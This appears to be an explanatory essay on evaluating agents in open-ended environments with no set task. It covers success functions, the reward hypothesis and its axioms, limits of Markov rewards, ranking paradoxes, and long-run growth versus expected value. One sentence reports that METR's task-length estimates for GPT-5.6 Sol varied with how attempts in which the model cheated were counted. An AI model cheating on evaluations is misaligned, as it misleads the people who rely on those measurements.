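# Evaluating agents in open-ended environments that set no task

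## What a task supplies and what is missing without one

An agent, in the broad sense common to biology, economics and computer science, is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a company or a computer program. Researchers in artificial intelligence usually evaluate how well an agent has done by setting a task, which is a goal fixed in advance and a rule for determining when, or how far, the agent has reached it. Ecosystems, markets and communities are open-ended environments, where several influences act on an agent at once, new conditions can appear at any time, and no task defines what counts as success.

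A chess program plays for a result that the rules of chess define, so anyone who knows the rules can tell who won a finished game. A fox in a wood hunts, hides, defends a territory, breeds and eventually dies, but there are no rules for ranking these activities or deciding when to score them. A firm is also hard to evaluate, even though it keeps accounts. It can raise this year's profit by cutting maintenance, and its owners, staff and customers may each want something different from it.

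### How a fixed success function makes a benchmark possible

In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016) define a problem as a starting state, goal states to reach and failure states to avoid, and a task as a problem that somebody has assigned to an agent. Their example is a simplified car on a frictionless surface, which starts at position 2 and must get beyond position 10 before time 5 with some energy left. An observer can measure position, time and energy, which leaves no doubt about whether a run succeeded. They add that an evaluator who wants to compare two systems must hold both the task and the environment constant, because otherwise the difference in results may have nothing to do with the systems.

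Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from numerical feedback, has a compact vocabulary for all this. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action given what it observes. A *reward function*, R, gives the agent a number at each step, and learning consists in adjusting the policy until the expected total of these numbers (with later ones usually counting for less) is as large as possible. A *success function*, G, belongs to the evaluator. It scores a whole trajectory, meaning the full course of what the agent did and what happened to it. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, writes the worth of a policy π as

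J(π) = E[G(T)]

where T is a trajectory and E stands for the average over the starting conditions and accidents that the agent may meet. For chess, G can be 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. A program that wins 60 games out of 100, draws 20 and loses 20 then has an estimated J of 0.7.

R and G can be different functions. A trainer might reward a chess program for every piece it captures, because captures tend to lead to wins, and end up with a program that takes pawns while it is being checkmated. The evaluator can call this a fault because G is independent of R and the program scores badly on G. Without G, the evaluator could only report that the program captures many pieces, and would have no basis for calling its play good or bad.

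A benchmark works, then, because someone has fixed G, but fixing it involves choices even when the tasks are defined. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, estimated how long a software task takes a human if OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete it half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

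### Three obstacles to a single success function

Bailey does not expect anyone to find a unique G for a real open-ended system. His example is trying to name an animal's single goal in an ecosystem, and with it the right measure of the animal's success. He gives three reasons: several related tasks are under way at once; the agents and their challenges change over time; and agents face trade-offs that nobody has made explicit, including those between lower-level rewards and higher-level success.

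Agents with several simultaneous tasks are hard to compare, as an example from ecology shows. A vixen with cubs has to both feed and guard them, and time spent on one task is lost to the other. Suppose that one vixen raises four thin cubs and her neighbour raises two strong ones. An evaluator can score them by giving points for each cub and each kilogram, but which vixen ranks higher depends on the weights, and nothing in the vixens' environment establishes which weights are right.

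A measure of performance can become less useful as the environment changes. While people rent films on disc, the number of rentals per shop is a sensible measure of how well a rental firm is run. Once its customers start to watch films online, the same measure gives the best score to the manager who stays longest in a declining business. Profit remains a more useful measure after the change, but a firm that invests in the new business may show losses for years before it shows a gain, so the result depends on when the evaluator looks. The firm also changes as it hires different people and sells different things. Thórisson and colleagues required a constant environment for a fair comparison, but here both the environment and the agent change.

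Social life offers examples of unknown trade-offs. Someone in an online community finds that quarrelsome posts bring many replies, which are the lower-level reward. Over a year the quarrels may drive other members away or revive a forum they found boring, and nobody knows which at the time of posting. The number of replies is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the success one cares about, but here the evaluator cannot be sure whether a high number is good. In Bailey's example, by contrast, the lower-level reward may lead to a good outcome. Agents that seek only the reward for eating may live longer and so produce a larger population, although their reward function does not include population size.

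Ignorance about trade-offs can be reduced, since the forum's moderators could track who leaves after a quarrel. The evaluator can settle the weights by choosing them, provided that they admit to having made a choice. Change is the hardest of the three obstacles to overcome, because a function written today cannot give a sensible score to a product, a rival or a disease that does not exist yet. Bailey offers these obstacles as reasons to expect his claim to hold, but does not prove it. He denies only that there is a *unique* success function. A reasonable person could still defend many functions for the fox or the firm, each of which gives a definite answer to some narrower question. These functions can score the same behaviour differently, and the evaluator then has to justify using one rather than another.

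### Whose success, and for how long

Part of the disagreement comes from the *level* of evaluation, the unit whose success the evaluator judges. This may be the individual agent, its population or the whole system around them. A fox that catches every rabbit within reach does well as an individual this winter. If all the foxes hunt as she does, the wood as a system loses its rabbits, and the fox population may starve the next winter. Similarly, a firm that drives out its last competitor does very well by its own accounts, but the market does poorly if judged by the choice it gives buyers. In both examples, evaluators can agree on the facts and still reach different verdicts because they are judging different units.

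Agents without a set task could be judged by whether they survive. Bailey favours this over a permanent objective written by the modeller, reasoning that only agents that behave well will survive. Persistence, the continued existence of an agent, a lineage, a population or a system, is usually easy to observe, and most other kinds of success depend on it. It resembles what Thórisson and colleagues call a maintenance task, in which the agent must keep some quantity near a target until a stated time. But persistence alone doesn't specify what must be maintained or for how long. Every fox dies, so an individual's survival can only be judged up to some date. The result also depends on whether the evaluator looks at individuals, lineages or populations. A lineage may outlast the population it came from, and a population may persist while most of its members live short and hungry lives. Bailey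 also had to choose a level and a time horizon, and made the reasonable choice to judge the population in simulations that run for a set time.

### Rare rewards, hidden goals and missing goals

People who say that an agent "has no clear goal" may have quite different situations in mind, and the remedies differ.

Sometimes everyone knows the goal, but the agent gets little feedback on the way to it. For example, a chess program may receive its only reward at the end of the game. In an example of Bailey's, a simulated animal earns a reward only for each surviving offspring, so it must do many unrewarded things, perhaps repeatedly, before the first reward, and it is unlikely to do them all by chance. Researchers respond by adding rewards for exploring, or for getting better at predicting what will happen next. The lack of feedback makes the agent harder to train, but the evaluator still has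 G and can apply it to whatever the training produces.

In other cases a goal exists but the agent does not know it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of this kind, built by the ARC Prize Foundation. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses from a handful of actions. It gets no instructions or stated objective, so it must work out by trial what the game is about. Every level still has a win condition that the designers wrote, and they score an agent by how few actions it needs compared with human players. They call it an "opinionated decision" to combine data, time, computation and risk into that single number.

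AI systems scored below 1% on these games in March 2026. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning between moves. With that software and at its highest effort setting, the model needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. So a strong model can now find a hidden goal very efficiently, at least in a small deterministic world. These results don't show whether it would do well where there is no goal to find. ARC Prize describes the mechanics and goals of its games as closed-ended and says that they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

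An agent may also seem to have a goal that the observer does not know. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward function from behaviour. Bailey objects that several reward functions may fit the same behaviour, and that the inferred one is no guide to situations the agent has never met. He also uses a thought experiment to argue that even a complete record of the rewards would not reveal the goal behind them. In the thought experiment, a population's reward for eating rises to the maximum while every other reward falls away. An observer who could see all those numbers would conclude that eating is what matters. But the eating might starve out a second species that competes for space. The pressure behind the change would then be competition for space, which the population could have relieved in some other way.

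Bailey's wording is slightly inconsistent here. He speaks of hidden goals and of an "unobservable success metric" that his simulated agents should come to maximise, but in his problem statement he says that no unique metric is to be expected. If the fox has one goal that observers cannot see, better observation might in principle uncover it. If she has no single goal, observation cannot supply the missing function, and anyone who wants a score must choose what to score. Bailey's three reasons support the second reading.

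### Two senses of "open-ended"

The word "open-ended" also causes confusion because researchers use it for two properties, either of which can occur without the other. Bailey calls an environment open when it sets no clear task, exerts several influences at once and may present new phenomena at any time. The older sense, according to *Causality in the human niche* (2025), comes from research on evolutionary algorithms and artificial life, where it describes systems that keep producing true novelty rather than systems that are merely complex.

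*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) formally defines this second sense. A system is open-ended for a given observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. Novel means that, however much the observer has learned by some date, harder-to-predict products are still to come. Learnable means that seeing more of the system's past makes any later product easier to predict. One of the paper's leading examples is AlphaGo, the Go program that improved by playing against itself. During training it kept finding strategies that surprised expert players, who improved by studying them. AlphaGo is open-ended by this definition even though it had a definite task, which was to win at a game whose rules settle the winner. An environment can also set no task and fail to be open-ended in this sense. For example, nobody sets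 the fish in a pond a task, but the pond may go for decades without producing anything that surprises a biologist.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, argue that the novelty definition is inadequate because an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They instead consider how much information about the environment an agent needs to reach a given level of reward, and call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep that amount growing in proportion to time. A row of ten slot machines is not open-ended by this definition, because once the agent knows which machine pays best, it has nothing more useful to learn. Their positive example amounts to an endless row of switches, each of which raises or lowers the reward by a fixed amount when turned on. Most of them lower it, so the agent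 has to find out which to turn on, and there are always more to try. Because the definition measures improvement by reward, it assumes a reward function that stays valid throughout, which an environment without a task does not provide.

"Open-ended" is also used more loosely for tasks such as writing a story, where the assignment is clear but no answer key exists. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models on writing and roleplay tasks of this kind and scored the results with written criteria. As a model learned to satisfy the criteria, the scores became a less reliable guide to quality, and even a comprehensive scoring system did not stay reliable through training if it was fixed. The researchers therefore revised the scoring system as the model changed. They could still check the outcome against a standard that did not come from the reward, because outside judges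 compared the finished texts.

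## Formal results on combining scores and ranking agents

The ranking of the two vixens depends on the weights that the evaluator gives to cubs and kilograms. A small example shows how much such a choice can matter. Suppose that three agents have marks out of ten on two tasks. A gets 9 and 2, B gets 6 and 6, and C gets 2 and 9. If the first task has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the totals are

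A: 9w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 7w

B: 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6

C: 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

A comes first if w is above 4/7, C comes first if w is below 3/7, and B comes first in between. Three evaluators who agree on all six marks can therefore still pick three different winners by using different weights. Equal weights favour B, but using them is also a choice. If the evaluator had marked the second task out of 100 and added the marks, C would have won with 92 points to B's 66 and A's 29.

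Now suppose that B gets only 5 and 5. Whatever the weights, either A or C has a total of at least 5.5, so B never comes first. Someone who needs an agent without serious weaknesses might still pick B, because its lower mark is 5 and the others' is 2. This evaluator also uses a single number, the lower of the two marks. So even if one number can express what an evaluator wants, a weighted sum of separate scores may not produce it.

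### The conditions behind the reward hypothesis

The best-known claim that a single number is enough is the *reward hypothesis* of the computer scientist Richard Sutton. The hypothesis is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of one number that the agent receives step by step. Taha dates it to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies the assumptions needed for the hypothesis to be true. It describes a goal as a set of preferences between *histories*, where a history is the sequence of everything the agent observed and did. Because chance plays a part, the preferences must also cover gambles, such as an even chance of one history or another. Given some assumptions about how preferences between histories carry over to policies, the hypothesis holds if and only if the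 preferences satisfy five axioms.

Four of these come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. *Completeness* means that, for any two gambles, the evaluator either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* rules out circular preferences. Under *independence*, someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate. *Continuity* means that if B lies between A and C in value, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

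Preferences that satisfy these four axioms can be represented by a utility u, a number for each history whose expected value puts all gambles in the right order. The agent's reward for a step could then be the change in utility which that step brings about. But to calculate the change one may have to remember everything that happened before. The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, removes this need. If the same step t comes before two histories A and B, the preference between them may weaken by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but it may not change in any other way:

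u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

It follows that u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). The worth of a course of events is the reward for its first step plus the discounted worth of everything after it. A reward that depends only on the latest step, like r(t), is called a *Markov reward*.

Completeness is probably the hardest axiom to meet in an open-ended environment, because the evaluator needs preferences about every possible history before the agent starts, including histories with products that do not exist yet. Bowling and colleagues assume a finite set of possible observations, but a finite set of camera images can in principle show any future product. The evaluator would then need a preference between any two films the camera could record. Even familiar values may be hard to compare. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy, and point out that some versions of utility theory do not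 require completeness.

A goal that includes a limit on some quantity can violate independence. One example is a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Suppose its owner wants as many passengers as possible, provided that average energy use stays at or below 10 units an hour. Plan A carries 4 passengers an hour on 10 units and plan B carries 8 on 12 units. B exceeds the limit, so the owner must choose A. Plan C carries one passenger an hour on 6 units. If a coin toss decides between A and C, the taxi carries 2.5 passengers an hour on 8 units on average, and a toss between B and C gives 4.5 passengers on 9 units. Both gambles respect the limit and the second carries more people, so the owner now prefers the gamble that contains B, a reversal that no single reward can reproduce.

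Continuity fails for an ecologist who would not accept any risk of losing a species, however small, for a larger harvest. Temporal γ-indifference fails when the right choice depends on what came before. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to add 0 or 1. An evaluator who strongly dislikes variation wants the agent to choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so that the total is always 1. The agent cannot learn this from a reward that depends only on the latest step. The designer can fix this by making the reward depend on the earlier result too, which is easy here because there is only one. It is much less clear how much of the past to include for a community with years of quarrels and friendships.

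It is reasonable to require one person's preferences to be transitive, but a group's preferences may not be, as the voting example below shows. Comparing policies over time is also difficult. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some point on, its results are always at least as good. If two policies for managing a population that booms and crashes kept swapping the lead forever, this definition would rank neither above the other.

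Even when all the axioms hold, the resulting number has limited meaning. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) stresses that a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, because it only helps to express an order of preference. If we multiplied all of a vixen's rewards by ten, she would have the same reasons to act. So when two agents have different reward functions, comparing their totals doesn't show which did better.

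### Behaviour that no Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who can influence a learning agent, Bob, only through a reward. She decides which policies are acceptable and looks for a Markov reward that gives them all a higher value than any other policy. Sometimes no such reward exists. For example, on a grid where Bob's state is just his position, Alice cannot express "always move in the same direction". The acceptable policies are always going north, always going south, always going east and always going west, but no Markov reward gives all four a higher value than every policy that mixes directions.

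Suppose there are two situations and two actions, and Alice wants Bob to use a different action in each situation but doesn't mind which action goes with which. If the reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, the two actions must be equally good in each situation. But then using the same action twice is also optimal, which Alice wanted to rule out. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that each situation has its own list of best actions, and a policy is optimal whenever it uses only actions from those lists.

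No Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. That policy is optimal only if all three moves are equally good, in which case playing rock every time is also optimal, although a human opponent would soon learn to beat it.

These results limit what an agent can be taught through rewards, but they don't limit evaluators in the same way. The success function G scores a whole trajectory, so it can give 1 to every run in a single direction and 0 to the rest. Alice can also avoid the problem by letting Bob remember his first move and making the reward depend on it.

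Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small artificial environments, 200 for each setting they tried. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the policies in a set became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even if no single reward suits them all. Alice therefore needs to know which environment Bob will be in. In an open-ended environment she can't know this for long, and a reward that expressed her wishes well at first may stop doing so after the environment changes.

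### Whether one reward is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make a different and bolder claim than Sutton's, proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that only tries to reduce its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. Even a very simple reward can require many abilities if the world is rich enough. An agent that gets one point for each round pebble it collects may need to learn about tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help it.

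Their best evidence is AlphaZero, which learned Go from a signal that was 0 until the game ended, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames separately and had great difficulty combining them. AlphaZero learned all three while learning to win.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that animals and people have several conflicting objectives, which a scalar (a single number) cannot represent properly. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days, and the value of food relative to water changes with how hungry or thirsty the animal is. Silver and colleagues had said that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a weighted sum never selects certain reasonable compromises, such as agent B with marks of 5 and 5. They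 also argue that a scalar cannot represent every strict order of priority, such as putting any gain in safety before any gain in speed. They add that an agent that receives separate rewards can learn about all of them at once and adapt quickly when priorities change, while an agent that has seen only the total has no basis for doing so.

One defence of the single reward is that an agent might develop separate drives in order to maximise it, much as selection for reproduction produced animals with hunger, thirst and social attachments. Vamplew and colleagues accept that this could happen in a machine, but think it more practical to design the separate objectives directly than to wait for an agent to change its internal structure.

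The two papers partly answer different questions. Silver and colleagues ask what produces intelligence and argue that many different rewards would produce much the same abilities. Their examples of rewards for a squirrel include satiation, survival time, freedom from pain and reproductive success. If they are right, the choice among these hardly affects how capable the squirrel becomes, but it matters a great deal for judging how well a particular squirrel has done, because a long-lived squirrel may have few young.

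Vamplew and colleagues' approach gives this evaluator more information, because a list of scores keeps details that a total loses. But a list does not rank agents until someone supplies a rule for trade-offs, and an agent with separate objectives also needs such a rule whenever it has to act. They suggest that the agent could sometimes ask for guidance. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system with separate objectives could detect that the right trade-off is unclear, and shut down safely or call a person. This seems more realistic than fixing every weight in advance, although they acknowledge that there may be no time to ask if the parrot flies straight into the production line.

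In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) want researchers to reconsider three habits of thought: focusing on models of the environment rather than of the agent, treating learning as finding a task's solution rather than as adaptation, and relying on the reward hypothesis. They would drop the first two entirely and keep a more qualified version of the reward hypothesis. If learning is adaptation, a test at the end of training has limited value, because the agent had no final solution to find. The evaluator would need to observe how the agent copes with successive changes.

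Hamidi and Deacon (2025) use evolutionary theory to respond to these three points in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, and compare reward with biological fitness. The comparison is useful partly because it shows that a single number may reveal little about an agent on its own. One can express a fox's fitness as its number of surviving offspring, but that number depends on the other foxes, the rabbits and the weather, so the same fox would have a different fitness in the next valley.

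### Voting cycles and benchmark averages

An evaluator might try to avoid weights by ignoring the size of the scores and treating each task's ranking of the agents as a vote. Suppose three tasks rank three agents as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | A | B | C |
| Task 2 | B | C | A |
| Task 3 | C | A | B |

Agent A beats agent B on tasks 1 and 3, B beats agent C on tasks 1 and 2, and C beats A on tasks 2 and 3. Every agent loses to another by two tasks to one, so majority voting produces a cycle with no winner. The same thing can happen if the three rankings come from a firm's owners, staff and customers. Each group has consistent preferences, but the majority's preferences violate the transitivity axiom, so no reward function can represent them.

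The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that no rule for combining several rankings of three or more candidates into one overall ranking can meet three conditions for every possible set of rankings. With tasks as the voters and agents as the candidates, the first condition is that if every task ranks A above B, the overall ranking must do so too. The second is that the overall order of A and B must depend only on how the tasks order those two, not on where they place a third agent. The third is that no single task may determine the overall ranking regardless of the others.

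Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only the order of the candidates. An average also uses the size of the scores, so the theorem does not show that benchmark averages are meaningless. Ranking by average never produces a cycle, because each agent's total is an ordinary number. But the evaluator has to assume that a point on one task is worth a fixed number of points on another, which brings back the problem of weights. The theorem also doesn't rule out ranking agents by order alone in particular cases. If A leads on every task, any sensible rule will put A first, and many sets of results contain no cycle.

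A third agent can again affect how two others rank, however, when evaluators rescale scores to make tasks comparable. Suppose they divide each score by the best score on that task and average the results. Agent P has raw scores of 10 and 6, and Q has 8 and 8. P's average is 0.875 and Q's is 0.9, so Q leads. Then a new agent, R, enters with scores of 2 and 16, which raises the best score on the second task. The averages become 0.69 for P, 0.65 for Q and 0.6 for R. P now leads Q, although neither agent's raw scores have changed and R ranks last. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, would avoid this reversal, because rescaling a task multiplies every agent's mean by the same factor. But it treats doubling a score as equally valuable on every task, and evaluators may have no good reason to believe that.

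### Why a ranking needs a reference population

In a market or an ecosystem, the other agents are a large part of the challenge. Biologists call a strategy's payoff *frequency dependent* when it depends on how common the strategy and its rivals are. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock does well if most opponents choose scissors and badly if most choose paper. Similarly, a program's profit in a trading tournament depends partly on which other programs have entered.

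The Elo system, which Arpad Elo developed for chess, ignores this. It gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers, with a lead of 400 points corresponding to odds of 10 to 1. Suppose rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock, each in nine games out of ten. Odds of 9 to 1 correspond to a lead of about 382 points, so rock should be 382 points above scissors and scissors 382 above paper, which puts rock about 763 points above paper. With that gap, paper should win about one game in 82 against rock, but it wins nine in ten. No set of Elo ratings can fit these results. If the three play each other equally often, the system gives them equal ratings and wrongly predicts an even game for every pair.

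The ratings also depend on who takes part. In a rock-paper-scissors tournament with one rock player, one paper player and two scissors players, rock wins two of its three games and paper wins only one. Each scissors player wins one game, loses one and draws one. The extra scissors player puts rock first without rock playing any better, so someone could promote rock by entering more scissors players.

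Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed *Nash averaging* as a remedy. It uses a second game in which two players each choose the probabilities with which they pick an agent to compete for them. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own probabilities. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one with the most evenly spread probabilities. An agent's rating is its average result against opponents drawn from this equilibrium. If the agents are rock, paper and scissors, each has a probability of one third and a rating of zero. If a second scissors agent is added, the two scissors agents share a probability of one third, and no agent's rating changes.

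The method can also weight tasks. One player picks agents to get high scores, while the other picks tasks to keep the scores low. With the original marks of the agents A, B and C, this weights the tasks equally and puts B first. But the evaluator still has to choose a scale. If the second task is marked out of 100 and the calculation uses the raw marks, the player who wants low scores always picks the first task and A wins, whereas simply adding the same marks made C the winner.

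Nash averaging has other limits as a measure of success. It assumes an opponent who looks for weaknesses, which suits poker better than a job in which most days are ordinary. If one agent wins 51% of its games against each of the others, the equilibrium puts all its weight on that agent, and results among the others no longer affect the ratings. The ratings also depend on which agents are in the pool, so adding one may change them all. Finally, the ratings measure performance against the equilibrium mix of agents, whereas a fox's success depends on its actual neighbours, who may be far from that mix.

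Biologists often ask whether a rare newcomer can grow in an existing population. This *invasion test* is fairly simple to apply because rare newcomers mostly meet residents and hardly ever each other. The hawk–dove game, a standard model of animal contests associated with John Maynard Smith, illustrates the test. Two animals compete for a prize worth 4. Doves never fight, so two doves get 2 each on average. A hawk takes the whole prize from a dove. Two hawks fight until one wins the prize and the other suffers an injury worth −10, so they average −3 each.

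A rare hawk in a population of doves earns 4 while the doves earn 2, and a rare dove in a population of hawks earns 0 while the hawks earn −3. Each strategy increases when it is rare, so neither is better in general. The mixture settles at 40% hawks, where both strategies earn 1.2. That is less than the 2 that every animal earned when there were only doves, so newcomers that earn more than the residents can leave the whole population worse off.

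The invasion test suits environments without a task because reproduction combines the effects of hunting, hiding and guarding, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose weights for them. The test therefore needs reproduction or something equivalent, such as traders copying a successful program. A positive result applies to the residents and conditions tested, and a newcomer that grows while rare may decline once it is common. Growth over many good and bad years can also differ from growth in an average year.

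### Comparing a group with its separate members

Leonard and Levin (2022), in *Collective intelligence as a public good*, propose measuring a group by the difference between what it achieves and what its members could achieve on their own, after allowing for trade-offs and for resources used, such as attention and energy. The difference can be all or nothing, as when animals carry an object too big for any one of them. It can also be a matter of degree, as with sensors that each take noisy measurements of one part of a changing signal. If the sensors share information often enough, through a network that links them all, each can estimate the whole signal as accurately as a central computer that receives every measurement.

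Another of their examples is a team of robots that spread out to monitor a region and perform better the closer they are to the places they watch. Suppose the region is a kilometre of shore. A single robot does best in the middle, where its average distance from a random point on the shore is 250 metres. Two robots that ignore each other would both go to the middle, and the average distance would still be 250 metres. If they coordinate, each can take the centre of one half, and the average distance to the nearer robot falls to 125 metres. By Leonard and Levin's measure, the benefit of acting as a group is 125 metres minus the cost of coordination.

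That cost may consist of battery charge, which an evaluator can subtract from metres only after choosing a conversion rate. The measure therefore still depends on weights, and Leonard and Levin write that the definition of performance will depend on "objectives and context". When several activities compete for the members' energy, the evaluator has to settle the relative benefits and costs of each. A group in a changing environment must also ignore unimportant disturbances while responding to important ones, and the evaluator has to decide how much weight to give each ability.

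The phrase "on their own" can refer to more than one baseline. In the hawk–dove game, an animal that finds the prize with no rival nearby keeps all 4, so a pair of doves, with 2 each, do worse together than apart. If the baseline is instead what animals earn in the mixture of hawks and doves, the pair are better off by 0.8 each. Leonard and Levin also suggest comparing a decentralised group with the same group under central control, which answers a different question.

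The evaluator must also decide who belongs to the group. Firms that secretly agree on high prices earn more than they would by competing, so a measure that covers only the firms counts their agreement as a collective success. A measure that also covers the buyers counts most of that gain as a transfer from buyers to firms, and the sales that no longer happen as a loss.

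## Formal results on short-term reward and long-term persistence

Bailey's formula for the value of a policy, J(π) = E[G(T)], averages over everything that might happen to the agent. When gains and losses multiply over time, as in investing and breeding, that average can be very high even though nearly every agent following the policy ends up with almost nothing.

### An average that few agents receive

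Suppose that a gambler bets everything she owns on a fair coin, round after round. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so her expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But a typical run contains as many tails as heads, and one of each multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a loss of 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, as multiples of what she started with,

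mean: 1.05^100 ≈ 131

median: 0.9^50 ≈ 0.005

Only about 14% of gamblers are ahead at this point. About one gambler in 62,000 throws at least 71 heads, and these gamblers account for more than half of the mean. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) describes the same pattern, in which almost everyone's wealth becomes negligible while a few exponentially growing fortunes dominate the average.

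In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) call a reward process *ergodic* if the average over many agents at one moment equals the average over one agent's endless run. The coin game is not ergodic, and reinforcement learning normally maximises the average over many agents. In an experiment they review, a standard learning algorithm chose what share of its wealth to bet each round. It learned to do better than betting everything, but its wealth still shrank over time.

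A smaller bet changes the typical result more than one might expect.

| Share of wealth bet each round | Mean after 100 rounds | Median after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 11.8 | 1 |
| 100% | 131 | 0.005 |

The mean rises with every increase in the bet, but the median is highest at 25%. To find this value, one maximises the *growth rate*

g = E[log(1 + r)]

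where r is the proportional gain or loss in a round. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so over many rounds the average growth in the logarithm of wealth comes close to g for almost every gambler. Betting everything gives g ≈ −0.053, and betting a quarter gives g ≈ +0.006.

The result also depends on whether the individual or the group is evaluated. If two gamblers each bet everything on a separate coin toss and split their combined money equally after each round, they still lose about 0.2% a round in a typical run. Three gamblers who do the same gain about 1.6%. A bet that ruins a person playing alone can therefore sustain a group, provided that the members' outcomes are independent and they share their money.

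One response for learning agents is to include growth in the objective. *Beyond expected value* (2025) combines the usual expected reward with an estimate of the time-average growth rate. A parameter between 0 and 1 sets the balance, which adds another weight that someone has to choose.

### Geometric-mean fitness and bet-hedging

Populations grow by multiplication, so the same arithmetic applies to them. In *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment*, Lewontin and Cohen (1969) showed that expected population size can grow without limit while the probability of extinction approaches one. Keiding (1974) explains in *Extinction and exponential growth in random environments* that a population in this simple model eventually dies out if the expected logarithm of offspring number is below zero, even if the expected number is above one. Biologists therefore often compare strategies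 by *geometric-mean fitness*, the constant yearly growth factor that would produce the same long-run growth.

The standard example is Dan Cohen's model of seed dormancy in annual plants, which *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* sets out. A seed that germinates produces many new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one. A seed that stays dormant may survive until the next year. Suppose that good and bad years are equally likely, a good year yields five seeds per plant, and 80% of dormant seeds survive. If every seed germinates at once, the expected growth factor is 2.5 a year, the highest possible, but the first bad year kills the lineage. If 40% germinate, the lineage multiplies by 2.48 in a good year and 0.48 in a bad one. The expected factor is only 1.48, but the geometric mean is 1.09, so the lineage grows by about 9% a year in the long run.

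*Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* uses *bet-hedging* to mean a strategy that raises geometric-mean fitness but lowers arithmetic-mean fitness. Delayed germination is the classic example, and *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* reports that it has been clearly demonstrated in desert plants. An evaluator who counted seedlings after one good spring would rate these plants below a species whose seeds all germinated.

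Bad weather affects all of Cohen's seeds together. John Gillespie studied a different kind of risk, in which each individual has its own good or bad luck. He suggested that selection generally favours strategies with less variation in the number of offspring. *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics* tests this in simulations where a cautious individual always gets a payoff of 10 and a bold one gets 5 or 15 with equal probability. Both strategies have the same average payoff, but the cautious one took over in 53 to 56% of runs, at every population size from 10 to 1,000. This advantage is small compared with the seeds' case, where a strategy that ignores bad years is sure to fail.

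### The Kelly criterion and Samuelson's objection

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, arrived at the same quantity in 1956 while studying gambling. The *Kelly criterion* is to choose the bet that maximises E[log(1 + r)]. In the coin game, that bet is a quarter of one's wealth. Kelly reasoned that the law of large numbers makes the shares of good and bad rounds predictable over a long run, so a bettor should plan for the typical shares.

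The economist Paul Samuelson agreed that a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than someone who follows a different strategy for long enough, but he denied that this makes the strategy best for everyone. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, first published in 1971, Samuelson (2011) proves that for a whole family of reasonable attitudes to risk the Kelly bet is never optimal, however long the sequence. A person who values each extra dollar equally should bet everything on the coin, because her aim is the highest mean. A more cautious person, who wants to minimise the expected value of 1/wealth, should bet about 12%. Neither makes an arithmetic error by refusing to bet 25%. Samuelson repeated the point in 1979 in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (2011), where he contrasts the Kelly bettor with one who acts to meet his "own tastes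 for risk".

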